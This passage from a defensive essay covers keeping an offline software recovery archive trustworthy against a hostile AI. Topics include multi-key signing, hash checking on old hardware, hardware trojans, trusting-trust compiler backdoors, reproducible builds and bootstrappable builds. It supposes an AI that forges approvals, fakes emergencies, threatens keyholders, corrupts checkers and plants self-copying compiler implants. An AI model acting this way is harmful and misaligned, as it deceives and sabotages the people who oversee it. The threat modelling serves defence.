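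Deception may be the easiest approach, because honest keyholders will sign a forged archive if they believe it is genuine. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although moving the money required several people's signatures. The hackers had altered the web page where signers reviewed transactions, so that it showed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different one. An archive's keyholders should therefore each calculate the root independently, as for the printed copies, and compare results before anyone signs.

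An AI could also invent an emergency, such as by claiming that the archive has a back door and the keyholders must sign a new edition that night. A video call wouldn't prove the request was real. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. The archive's makers can agree in advance that keyholders will sign only in person, on a date announced months earlier, whatever anyone tells them.

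PTI can't be that strict, because DNS lookups would start to fail if its signatures expired. Its practice statement allows management to vary the controls after a disaster. At the April 2020 ceremony, early in the pandemic, PTI signed keys for nine months instead of three, and Wessels and Arends mention that people later attended remotely. These were sensible decisions, but a hostile AI could cause a crisis in order to get the rules relaxed. Nothing breaks if a new edition of an archive is a year late, so its makers can refuse all exceptions.

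Bribes and threats are harder to rule out. Choosing keyholders from different countries and employers makes it harder to pressure three of them at once, and a keyholder who is approached can warn the others. Publishing their names lets outsiders check that they are independent but also gives the AI a list of targets. Keeping the names secret would probably not help much, since an AI that had read the organisers' email would already know them.

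### Destroying the keys after sealing

The keyholders can destroy their secret keys after signing the archive. An AI that appeared later could not get the keys by stealing them or threatening the keyholders, so it could forge a signature only by breaking the signature scheme.

Nobody can prove that a key is gone. Witnesses can watch someone crush a device, and IANA published a certificate of destruction for two HSMs after the August 2026 ceremony, but neither witnesses nor a certificate can rule out an earlier copy. Separate keys reduce this risk because if three of the five keyholders destroy every copy of their keys, the other two can't meet the 3-of-5 rule, even if both secretly kept copies. If each key has an independent 10% chance of surviving in a copy that the AI can get, the risk of forgery is again 0.0086.

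Once the makers destroy the signing keys, they can no longer correct the archive. If they find a back door in one of its compilers a month later, they can't sign a repaired edition, or even a warning, with the keys that people already trust. They would have to distribute new public keys, and people would have to work out whether those were genuine. Destroying the keys is still probably the right choice for an archive with a single edition, provided the makers leave time to review the contents before they sign.

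Archive makers who plan several editions can print a separate set of public keys for each one in advance, then destroy each set of secret keys after using it. An AI that stole the remaining keys in 2030 could forge the 2031 edition but not the 2027 one, so people who doubted the newer archive could fall back on the older one. This works only if the keyholders generate each edition's keys independently. Programs often calculate all the one-time keys in an LMS tree from a single seed, and anyone with that seed could recreate the destroyed keys.

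## Can the machine that does the checking be trusted?

Printed roots and signatures help only people who can calculate a hash correctly, and hashing a terabyte takes a machine. An AI that controls the machine can fake the result without breaking SHA-256. Because the expected root is public, a malicious program can carry a copy of it, spend a plausible thirteen hours reading the film, and then display the stored root. It can just as easily report that an invalid signature is valid.

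Using a checking program from the archive doesn't solve this. Anyone who replaced the archive could have replaced the program as well, and the new program would accept the new archive. Hashing the program before using it would require another checker. Even a genuine copy runs on a processor and an operating system that may change its result.

### Why known answers aren't enough

People can test a checker on inputs whose hashes they already know, such as "hello", whose hash should begin 2cf24dba. These tests find broken programs, but a malicious program can pass them all. It hashes every input correctly, but if the resulting root matches the forged archive's, it displays the genuine archive's root instead. Testers would see the substitution only if they happened to try the forged archive.

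Tests have missed even accidental errors for years. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, tested 86 reference programs from NIST's SHA-3 competition and found bugs in 41. One bug, in every submitted version of the finalist BLAKE, had gone unnoticed for seven years and made it easy to change a message without changing the program's hash. Mouha (2025) explains in *The Road from Academic Research to OpenSSL Contributions* that BLAKE-256 works on 64-byte blocks, and if the program received one piece of data shorter than a block and another of exactly 64 bytes, it could skip one of them. A similar bug in another finalist, Grøstl, lasted from 2008 to 2023 and appeared only with a particular compiler.

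Very long inputs have caused several of these failures. *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha and Celi, 2020) reports that inputs of about 4 GiB or more sent 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's officially validated library into an endless loop. The official tests had stopped at 65,535 bits, or about 8 KiB. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, also by Mouha and Celi, describes a worse flaw, dating from January 2011, in the SHA-3 designers' own code. According to Mouha, an attacker could use it to run their own code on the computer doing the hashing. A forged archive could therefore be used to take over a checking machine that had not been tampered with before it read the archive.

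A Merkle tree avoids bugs that depend on long inputs, because the checker doesn't have to hash the archive in one piece. It hashes chunks, which are 1,057 bytes with their prefix and random number, and pairs of hashes, which are 65 bytes with their prefix. People can test those two lengths thoroughly, but this won't expose a deliberate substitution.

### What proofs about hash programs assume

Programmers can prove that a program gives the right answer for every input, instead of testing it on examples. Appel's *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive* does this for the SHA-256 code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. If someone hid a false answer for one input inside the hash function, the proof would fail. But they could still hide it in the part of the checker that reads the chunks or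 displays the root, so the checker's makers would need to prove those parts correct too.

Bhargavan, Protzenko and Beurdouche describe HACL\*, a library that includes SHA-256. Its developers wrote it in a language designed for proofs and then translated it into readable C. Proofs about code already in commercial use may cover less. The proofs in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* apply only to fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. This limitation matters for general software but would hardly matter here, because the archive's tree uses only two input sizes.

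All these proofs assume that the formal description of the hash function matches the published standard, which someone has to check, and that the proof-checking software is correct. They also concern source code, which a compiler still has to translate. Both Appel's proof and HACL\* can be used with CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, but people have found bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof doesn't cover, including some that silently produced wrong code.

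The proofs assume that the processor follows its instructions and that the program on the machine is the one that was proved correct. They are therefore most useful before the makers seal the archive. The makers can check the proof on several of their own computers, then print the program so that people can enter it on a machine they trust.

### Calculating SHA-256 by hand

SHA-256 is simple enough to calculate without a computer. Its inner function, which takes one 64-byte block through the 64 steps, keeps eight 32-bit numbers, A to H. In each step, a person would do the following:

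1. At each of the 32 positions, write down whichever bit, 0 or 1, is in the majority among A, B and C.
2. Write out A three times, rotated right by 2, 13 and 22 places. At each position, write 1 if an odd number of the three copies have a 1 there, and 0 otherwise.
3. At each position, copy the bit from F if E has a 1 there, or from G if E has a 0.
4. Write out E three times, rotated right by 6, 11 and 25 places, and combine the copies in the same way as for A.
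5. Add together H, the results of steps 3 and 4, a fixed constant and a 32-bit word derived from the data. Drop any carry beyond 32 bits.
6. Add this sum to D to get the new E. Add it to the results of steps 1 and 2 to get the new A. Each of the other numbers moves along one letter, so the old A becomes B and the old E becomes F.

The 64 constants come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, so people can recalculate them if they suspect a misprint. After the last step, they add each of the eight numbers to its value from before the block and go on to the next block.

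In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper* (2014), Shirriff took 16 minutes and 45 seconds to do one step of SHA-256 by hand. Each call of the inner function has 64 steps, so at that speed it takes about 18 hours, and each block of data needs one call. A chunk of the example archive, with its prefix, random number and SHA-256 padding, fills 17 blocks, and each of the 30 pairs on its Merkle path fills two. Checking the chunk against a paper root therefore requires 17 + 60 = 77 calls, or 4,928 steps, which would take one person about 1,400 hours.

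That estimate is low because Shirriff timed the first step of a block, and from the 17th step on, people also have to calculate the data word. If they make a mistake, they have to redo the work from that point on, so two people should work separately and compare results after every step.

A suspect computer can safely supply the Merkle path. It can also print the values of A to H before and after every step, along with the words derived from the data. A hundred people could then divide up the steps, work without waiting for each other's results, and finish in about two working days. They would have to check every step and every word, because an AI needs only one false line to connect a forged chunk to the genuine root.

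### Old computers and calculators

Very old computers are much faster than people. The IBM 1401, announced in 1959, uses germanium transistors on circuit boards the size of playing cards instead of silicon chips. In *Bitcoin mining on a 55 year old IBM 1401 mainframe* (2015), Shirriff ran SHA-256 on a restored 1401 at the Computer History Museum. The machine has no instructions for handling individual bits, so the program stored each bit as a separate character. The program still finished one call of SHA-256's inner function in 40 seconds.

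Shirriff's program fitted on about 85 punched cards, and a person can compare the holes in a card with a printed listing. The program would need changes to handle more than one block, and people would have to punch the chunk and its path onto about 60 more cards. The calculation would take 51 minutes.

Shirriff also ran the Bitcoin calculation, which takes two calls per attempt, on two other historic machines. An Apollo Guidance Computer, a type that flew to the Moon, took 10.3 seconds per attempt (*Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer*, 2019). A Xerox Alto from the 1970s made 1.5 attempts per second (*Bitcoin mining on a vintage Xerox Alto*, 2017). The table applies these speeds to the example archive, assuming that the person or machine works without a break.

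| Checker | One call | One chunk and its path | 100 MiB compiler | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a pencil | 18 hours | 1,400 hours | 4,000 years | 42 million years |
| IBM 1401 | 40 seconds | 51 minutes | 2.5 years | 26,000 years |
| Apollo Guidance Computer | 5 seconds | 7 minutes | 4 months | 3,300 years |
| Xerox Alto | 0.3 seconds | 26 seconds | 8 days | 220 years |

Few people have access to a moon-landing computer, but home computers from around 1980 are common and roughly as fast as the Alto. Arms-control researchers have proposed using them for a similar problem. When inspectors measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead to confirm that it is real, the host country wants to be sure that the instrument won't reveal the warhead's design, and the inspectors want to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the instrument. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements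 and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes such an instrument, built around an Apple IIe and its 6502 processor.

There are two arguments for trusting old electronics. A slow processor with little memory leaves little room for hidden functions. It is also implausible that a manufacturer more than forty years ago built in a weakness to defeat a device nobody had yet designed. The second argument applies equally well to a recovery archive, since nobody in 1980 could have known the archive's root hash or planned for the AI attacking it.

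The 6502 is also unusually easy to inspect. It has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs, and others have built a working copy from separate transistors.

An old computer isn't necessarily safe. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so somebody could put a new, altered chip into one. Kütt and Glaser therefore suggest confirming the age of the parts or examining them with X-ray microscopes. Their instrument also loaded its program from a floppy disk and needed two newly built circuit cards. An archive team could avoid both by typing in a short program from a printed listing, followed by the 2,048 hexadecimal digits of each chunk. Typing this much is tedious but feasible for a few kilobytes.

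A programmable calculator is easier to find and store. The HP-16C, which Hewlett-Packard introduced in 1982 for programmers, can rotate and combine 32-bit numbers directly. If each step took two minutes, a person could check a chunk in about 160 hours instead of 1,400.

Microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in appliances and hobby kits, are a better choice for larger files. One that cost a few dollars in 2015 can hash a few megabytes a second, so it could hash the whole archive in about a week. But its program memory is rewritable, so somebody may have changed the program since then. A chip made before capable AI existed may also contain a human-made back door or mistake that an AI could later find.

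### Checking a random sample

People with only a slow trusted machine could use it to check a random sample of chunks. If an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the archive, the probability that a sample of *s* chunks includes at least one altered chunk is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*. If 1% is altered, checking 300 chunks gives a 95% chance of finding an altered chunk. The Alto could check that many in a little over two hours.

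The size of the archive hardly affects this result. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses the same calculation to check whether a storage company still has a customer's data. In their example, checking 460 random blocks detects a 1% loss with more than 99% probability.

A spot check, however, will almost certainly miss a single altered chunk. People would have to check 95% of the archive to have a 95% chance of finding it.

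Ateniese and colleagues deal with small changes by adding an error-correcting code. The owner can repair a few damaged blocks, so an attacker has to damage many blocks to do lasting harm, and checking a sample will probably reveal the damage. In their analysis, the code cut an attacker's chance of success from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10 billion. But the owner has to shuffle and encrypt the blocks to conceal which ones protect each other. An archive's makers would have to keep the encryption key from the AI for decades while making sure the people opening the archive could find it.

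A simpler option with a Merkle tree is to check every chunk of a program before running it, and use samples only to estimate how much of the remaining archive is intact. A 4 KiB program has four chunks, which even the IBM 1401 could check in under four hours.

### Malicious changes to chips

Modern computers can hash the whole archive quickly, but an attacker could hide a change, called a hardware trojan, among the billions of transistors in their chips. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 paper by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, showed that a trojan doesn't need extra circuitry. A transistor's behaviour depends on small quantities of added materials called dopants, and the researchers altered existing transistors by changing the type of dopant.

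The altered chip's wiring looks correct on every layer. The change therefore resists detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good, according to the researchers quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. They tried the method on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

A random number generator is an easier target than a hash checker, because nobody knows what it should produce next. A change to a chip's dopants is permanent, and in a circuit that calculates hashes it would usually cause constant errors, which tests with known answers would reveal. People therefore have more reason to fear this attack when they generate signing keys than when they check an archive.

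A trojan that stays inactive until something triggers it is more dangerous for a checker. Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* (2016) that an attacker can choose a trigger so unlikely that ordinary factory tests never set it off. Earlier digital triggers needed hundreds of logic gates, which made them easier to see, but the trigger in their design needs as few as one.

The trigger contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor takes a little charge from a nearby wire whenever the signal on that wire changes. Once full, it forces a chosen bit in the processor to a new value. According to notes on *A2*, this could be the bit that gives a program full control of the machine. Communications of the ACM reports that the Michigan team also built a chip containing the back door.

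A forged archive could contain data that sets off such a trigger, because the checker has to read the whole archive. But changing one bit would not be enough to make the checker display the genuine root. The AI would also need malicious code on the checker, or a way to make the processor run part of the archive as a program. And somebody would have had to alter the chip in the factory, probably years earlier. This attack would be difficult, but an AI with long-standing access to a chip manufacturer might manage it.

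### Looking inside a chip with infrared light

The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a cheap way to look for hidden circuitry without destroying the chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip. Huang (2023) uses light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres. The images show large and medium-sized features but not individual transistors in a modern chip, so Huang combines them with self-tests. He uses the images to rule out extra circuitry large enough to fake the test results, and the tests to look for smaller faults.

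The Baochip-1x, a chip with partly published source code, comes in packaging that allows infrared inspection. It is made with a 22-nanometre process, so its smallest features are far too small for infrared light to resolve. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) examines whether somebody could hide extra memory in it. If nobody inspected the chip, an attacker could add several kilobytes that stayed switched off until a program sent a secret sequence. But even a basic home setup would reveal an extra block of memory, because the smallest blocks are much larger than the details it can resolve.

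An attacker with special access to the factory might still be able to add a row to an existing block. Huang thinks infrared inspection would probably reveal the extra row at 22 nanometres but can't be sure, and estimates that at most a few dozen bytes could remain hidden. That is enough for a 32-byte hash root. The attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that used the root. If the factory made the chip before the archive existed, somebody would have to load the root later.

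Better infrared microscopes reveal more of a chip, but not everything. APS Physics describes a near-infrared microscope that resolved features of 100 nanometres inside silicon circuits, still several times the nominal size of the Baochip's process. An electron microscope can show much more, but using one usually requires destroying the chip. People can examine a few chips from a batch this way and use others from the same batch, but the ones they use may be different.

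Infrared inspection also depends on a computer. Huang's equipment takes a few hundred overlapping photographs of a fairly small chip, and software joins them. An AI that controlled this computer could remove a suspicious circuit from the picture. A person can see the 6502's features without a computer because they are about 8,000 nanometres across, large enough to see through the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope once the package is opened.

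### Comparing results from several unlike machines

People who can't fully trust any one machine can calculate the root on several and accept the archive only if every result matches the root recorded on paper. A forged archive then passes only if all the machines are corrupt. If each of three machines has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in 1,000. Accidental faults don't add to this risk, because a faulty machine has practically no chance of producing the expected root.

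The drawback is that any one corrupt machine can make people reject a genuine archive. With the same three machines, there is a 27% chance that at least one is corrupt. A majority vote would reduce that problem, but an AI would then need to control only two of the three machines.

If two machines read the same data and get different results, people can find out which one miscalculated. They follow the difference down the tree, as they would to find a damaged chunk, until they reach a calculation where the machines have the same input but different results. They then compare the machines' values for A to H after each step and find the first difference. One person can check that step by hand in about 17 minutes, or somewhat longer if the data word also needs checking. This works even if only one of the machines calculates correctly, and nobody has to repeat the whole calculation.

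As with the keyholders' devices, a shared part undoes much of this protection. If that part has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the risk of accepting a forgery rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Three laptops of different brands may have the same processor, the same built-in startup software and the same hash program. People should therefore choose different kinds of machine, such as a 1980s home computer, an old microcontroller and a recent laptop, and run hash programs that different people wrote.

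Separate programs can share mistakes too. All the submitted versions of BLAKE had the same bug, and 11 of Apple's hash functions failed in the same way, so calculating a second hash with the same library would not have helped. The SHA-3 designers' faulty code spread to other software, including Python and PHP. A compromised compiler could also put the same back door into programs that have nothing else in common.

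The storage device is the most likely part to be shared by accident. If people plug one hard drive into three uncompromised computers, all three depend on the small processor inside the drive. In 2015, researchers at the security company Kaspersky described espionage software that could rewrite the internal programs of hard drives from many manufacturers. A drive altered this way could supply genuine chunks during the check and malicious ones during installation. People would then install data that differed from what all three computers had correctly verified.

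Reading separate copies through different equipment helps with the check but doesn't ensure that people install the data they checked. The installing computer should hash each chunk as the chunk is loaded into memory, then install from memory without reading the drive again. If that computer isn't trustworthy enough, people can write the software to a write-once disc, check the disc on several machines with different drives, and install from it. Film has an advantage here because it contains no processor, although the film reader does.

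## Can the compilers and other programs in the archive be trusted?

Even if people have checked the whole archive on trustworthy machines and installed exactly what its makers sealed, the installed programs may still do things that appear nowhere in their source code. A processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code that people can read. Comparing the two by hand is impractical for anything as large as a compiler or an operating system.

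Recompiling everything doesn't prove that the programs can be trusted, because the only compiler available may come from the archive and contain a back door that no hash or signature would reveal.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can contain code that is missing from its source. Unix programmers wrote their C compiler in C, so they needed a working copy to build the next version.

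Thompson began with a harmless example. To add a symbol for the "vertical tab" character to a compiler, a programmer writes in the compiler's source that the symbol means character number 11, then builds the compiler. The new compiler has the value built in, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

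A back door can pass from one compiler to the next in the same way:

1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One detects the source of the Unix login program and adds a second password that only the attacker knows. The other detects the source of the compiler and adds both pieces to it.
2. The attacker builds a compiler from the altered source and installs it.
3. The attacker restores the original source, so that nobody who reads it will find anything wrong.
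4. A suspicious user reads the source, finds it clean and rebuilds the compiler. The installed compiler detects its own source and adds both pieces to the new copy.
5. Anyone who builds the login program with the new copy gets the back door too.

Thompson had actually carried out this attack in about 1975. The programmer Russ Cox asked for the code nearly fifty years later and describes running it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The attack took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It made the compiler about a fifth larger, from 10,724 bytes to 12,918.

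Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to copy his backdoored compiler. The group noticed something odd because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually ended up with a clean copy, but a more careful attacker would have avoided the bug that alerted them.

The attack was also fragile because it searched for exact lines of text, including the one that encrypts the password in the login program. Anyone who rewrote that line would have disabled the back door without knowing it was there. An attacker can reduce this risk by searching for many patterns, but each extra pattern adds another chance of a visible fault.

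### An attack through strip

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that doesn't depend on the source code. Its target is NixOS, a version of Linux whose packages can all be built from source. The build has to start with a "binary seed", a set of about twenty ready-made programs that includes a compiler. Builders use the seed to compile new copies of the same tools, then use those copies to compile everything else.

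The researchers altered one program in the seed, strip, and left all the source code and build instructions unchanged. Strip deletes debugging information and other unneeded data from finished programs. It does not compile anything, but NixOS runs it on nearly every program after compilation, so it routinely has permission to change them.

The build makes fresh copies of strip along the way, and the implant spread through them:

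1. The seed's unaltered compiler built a new copy of strip from clean source. The build then ran the altered strip on this copy, which added the implant.
2. At a later stage, a newly built compiler made another copy of strip, also from clean source. The build ran the infected copy from the earlier stage on it, and the implant spread again.
3. The last copy of strip became part of the standard tools and added the implant to the ordinary packages that people install.

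By the end, the standard tools no longer used or referred to anything in the seed.

The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Of its 3,791 programs that could be started from the command line, 3,790 printed the message the researchers had chosen as a sign of infection. The exception was Firefox, because its build instructions turn strip off. The infected programs included ones written in C, Rust and Go, since strip works on finished programs whatever language they were written in. Every package built, and the installer passed all of NixOS's functional tests for it.

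A real attacker would not print a message. Malka and colleagues point out that an implant could copy itself only into new versions of strip until it reached a chosen target, perhaps years later. This attack may not work on versions of Linux that don't run strip by default, but other tools could carry a similar one. A program called patchelf, which adjusts finished programs so they can find their libraries, meets all the conditions for carrying one. The copying tools install and cp are also plausible carriers.

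To use this attack on a recovery archive, an AI would have to replace one of about twenty files before the archive is sealed. It could break into the computer that produces the seed, or persuade the project's maintainers to accept a new seed.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if independent parties who start from the same source and tools get bit-for-bit identical output. The people who open an archive can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the copy they were given.

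Ordinary builds often fail this test without any tampering. The compiler may record the time or the name of its working folder, or files may end up in a random order. Developers fix these problems one at a time, for instance by making every build use the same date.

Reproducible builds are good at exposing an attacker who has tampered with one party's build computer. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders installed a program that waited for the compiler to start and then changed a source file. Someone who compiled the untouched source elsewhere would have got a different result. Bitcoin's developers adopted reproducible builds in 2011 because they feared someone might slip code into the official program to steal users' coins.

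Many packages are now reproducible, but no large version of Linux has reached 100%:

| System | Packages reproducible | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch Linux, all packages | 86.3% | Current status page | Arch Linux |
| Arch Linux, core packages | 95.5% | Current status page | Arch Linux |
| NixOS | 69% to 91%, generally rising | 2017–2023 | Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann |
| Debian 12 | 95.2% | November 2023 | Drexel and colleagues |

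The Arch figures come from Arch Linux's *Reproducible status*, which lists 2,026 packages that failed. The NixOS figures come from *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, and are based on more than 709,000 builds. Recorded build dates caused about 15% of the failures they found. The Debian figure comes from *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025).

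An attacker could hide a tampered package among the remaining failures, because one more is unlikely to attract attention when 2,026 packages already fail. The makers of a recovery archive can avoid this by leaving out any program that isn't reproducible. They need far fewer programs than Arch offers, and only 12 of Arch's 265 core packages fail, so they could probably repair or replace those 12.

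A more serious limit is that the builders all use the same tools. If the tools are compromised, a reproducible build "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary", as Courtès (2022) puts it. Everyone who started with the altered strip would get the same infected programs, so their hashes would match.

The NixOS study did not test for this kind of implant. As *Nix* (2026) notes, the researchers downloaded ready-made build tools and rebuilt each package separately. Even building those tools from scratch would not have exposed an implant if everyone had started from the same seed. To detect one, people need either a second set of tools that the attacker didn't control or a seed they can inspect.

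### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes how to test a suspect compiler with an independent one. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a different compiler for the same language:

1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler. If it isn't, the tester has to make the build reproducible before going on.
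2. Compile the same source with the independent compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler. Its machine code will look different, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as its source describes.
3. Compile the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it and the intermediate compiler are two versions of the same program. They should turn the same source into the same machine code, just as two different calculators should give the same answer to a sum. The tester doesn't run the suspect compiler in steps 2 or 3, so it can't add anything to the result. If the suspect compiler contains an implant that isn't in its source, the files will differ.

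The test works only if the two compilers agree on what the source means and the compiler being tested always produces the same output from the same input. The tester also needs a trustworthy machine to run the steps and compare the files.

The independent compiler may contain back doors, as long as they don't affect this test in the same way as the suspect compiler's. An AI that had infected both compilers could make their back doors match, so Wheeler recommends choosing an independent compiler with a separate history, preferably one much older than the suspect compiler and taken from its original discs. As with old computers for checking hashes, age helps because nobody could easily have written an implant for a compiler that didn't exist yet.

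Wheeler tried the method on TinyCC, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the independent one. The files didn't match at first, and after a long search Wheeler traced the differences to a bug in how TinyCC handled some 8-bit numbers and to two bytes of memory that it never set. After he corrected for these, the files were identical. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it should be investigated by someone who understands compilers.

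### Testing OCaml without a second compiler

Some languages have no independent compiler. OCaml had this problem, and its compiler comes with a ready-made copy of itself for building new versions. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) wrote a simple two-part substitute for that copy, called Camlboot.

One part is an interpreter, a program that runs OCaml code without compiling it first, written in a small subset of OCaml. The other is a compiler for that subset, written in Scheme. Each part is about 3,000 lines long and took about four weeks of work.

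Camlboot only had to be correct, so speed was not a goal. In one comparison, the OCaml compiler ran about 27,500 times slower under Camlboot than it normally does. The first complete run took about 30 hours, later reduced to less than four. The final result matched the official OCaml 4.07.1 files bit for bit.

This is good evidence that nobody had hidden a self-copying back door in those files. But the result depended on prebuilt copies of GCC and Guile (a Scheme system) and applied to only one version of OCaml. Later versions need an additional tool that is itself written in OCaml, and Courant and colleagues left those versions for future work.

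### Why this test misses the strip attack

People usually apply Wheeler's method by changing the compiler but keeping the other build tools the same. If an altered `strip` processes both the suspect compiler and the output of step 3, both files contain the implant, so they match and the test does not detect it.

Wheeler foresaw attacks through other tools. The paper suggests treating all the software on a computer, including the operating system, as the thing being tested and rebuilding it on a different system. That should expose an altered copy of strip, provided the different system doesn't use the same altered copy. But this is much more work, because every tool that could change a program needs an independent counterpart.

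Programs run without being stripped, so builders could defeat this attack more easily by skipping that step until they had compiled a new strip that the old one had never processed. This wouldn't help if the implant were in cp, because a build can't easily avoid copying files.

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, by de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025), describes an experimental compiler called Charon, whose machine code can be compared directly with the source. Anyone can calculate one number from a program's source and another from its compiled form, and the numbers match only if the two contain the same operations in the same order. Charon handles a restricted version of C that lacks features an operating system needs, so it can't yet replace the other methods.

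### Starting from 357 bytes

The Bootstrappable Builds project has a more direct solution: make the binary seed small enough for a person to read. Guix, another version of Linux, has gone furthest. Its seed was once about 250 MB of ready-made programs, far too much for anyone to inspect. In 2023, its developers announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program.

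That program is called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a file, ignores any comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* explains that hex0's own source is the same 357 bytes written as digits, with comments that say what they do. No compiler translates the source into the program, so any implant would have to appear in the digits. Someone with a manual for the processor can check all 714 of them by hand.

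The seed also fits in a single chunk of the example archive. The IBM 1401 described earlier could check it against a printed root in under an hour.

The builders then use hex0 to make a slightly more capable program, use that to make another, and so on. The main steps are:

| Program | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Writing programs as hexadecimal digits with comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | Using labels, so that programmers don't have to calculate the address of every jump |
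| M0 | Using names for the processor's instructions |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compiling a small part of the C language |
| GNU Mes | Running Scheme, including a C compiler written in Scheme |
| TinyCC | Compiling most ordinary C programs |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Compiling an early set of standard Linux tools |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Compiling C++, the language of newer versions of GCC |

The people doing this have source code for every program in the table. They build `strip` from source along the way, so there is no prebuilt copy for an AI to alter.

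The route uses very old software because newer software is harder to build from nothing. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and building the standard C library has required Python since 2018. An archive with only current versions would therefore be missing several of the steps.

### What lies beneath the seed

The 357-byte figure excludes some things, including the ready-made copy of Guile that Guix still uses to run the build instructions. That copy is about 25 MiB, roughly 73,000 times the size of hex0, and it handles the files at every step. An implant in it could do what the altered strip did.

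A developer's post, *Germ as Bootstrap Guile*, describes Germ, a small replacement for Guile that people could build from its own tiny seed. Germ can build GNU Hello, a program that prints a greeting, but the developer hadn't yet tried it on the full bootstrap sequence.

All these programs also need an operating system kernel to load them and read and write their files. Guix listed the Linux kernel among its unsolved problems in 2023. The kernel in turn depends on the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer and runs its drives, and on the processor, which may contain a hardware trojan. Thompson warned that back doors become harder to find at each lower level of the system, and that one in the processor's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

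People can reduce these risks by repeating the whole process on different kinds of computers. The builds are reproducible, so every computer should produce the same files. If a compromised kernel altered the files on one computer, they would differ from the files on the others, unless those had an implant with the same effect. Guix's method works only on PCs with x86 processors, which limits the choice of computers, but several companies have made these processors over several decades. A PC from around 2000 with a Linux disc of the same age could probably run at least the early steps.

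Starting from a tiny seed also works for only some languages. By 2022, volunteers had found routes to Rust and Java but not to current versions of Haskell. The route to Rust starts with a substitute compiler written in C++, which can build version 1.39 of the official compiler. Builders must then compile each later version with the one before it. Courant and colleagues estimated that reaching version 1.56 would take one or two days.

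Long routes like this give an attacker more versions in which to hide malicious code. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds self-copying code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. Later versions inherit the implant even though their own source is clean. People who rely on the route must therefore read what changed in every version, including those they use only as steps along it.

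### What the archive must contain

The people who open an archive can repeat these checks only if the makers have included everything the checks need. A normal build downloads missing parts from the internet, which may be unavailable or under the AI's control. The archive should therefore contain:

- the source of every program, including the old versions used as steps, and every patch to them
- exact build instructions that work without a network
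- the hex0 seed, also printed on paper with its comments
- at least one independent compiler for each important language, with its source and its history
- the expected hash of every intermediate program, so that people can find the step where a difference first appears
- an explanation of any known harmless differences.

Before sealing the archive, the makers should test the list by giving it to people who weren't involved and asking them to rebuild everything on an isolated computer. Missing files are still easy to replace at that stage but may be impossible to replace later.

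If a compromised tool had infected the makers' own builds, the expected hashes would come from infected programs. A clean rebuild would not match them, and people might throw away the good copy. The makers can guard against this by having separate teams calculate the hashes, each with a different starting compiler.

Most of the computing is manageable. The OCaml test takes four hours, and Rust takes a few days at most. Drexel and colleagues found that a computer needs at least 32 GB of memory to build every official Arch package, although a recovery archive could leave out the largest ones, such as web browsers. People can start with just a compiler, a kernel and a few basic tools, and build the rest later.

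Preparing the checks takes much longer than running them. Camlboot took two months of skilled work for a single language, and Guix's developers spent years reducing their seed. A recovery team could not do this during a crisis, so the archive's makers have to do it in advance.

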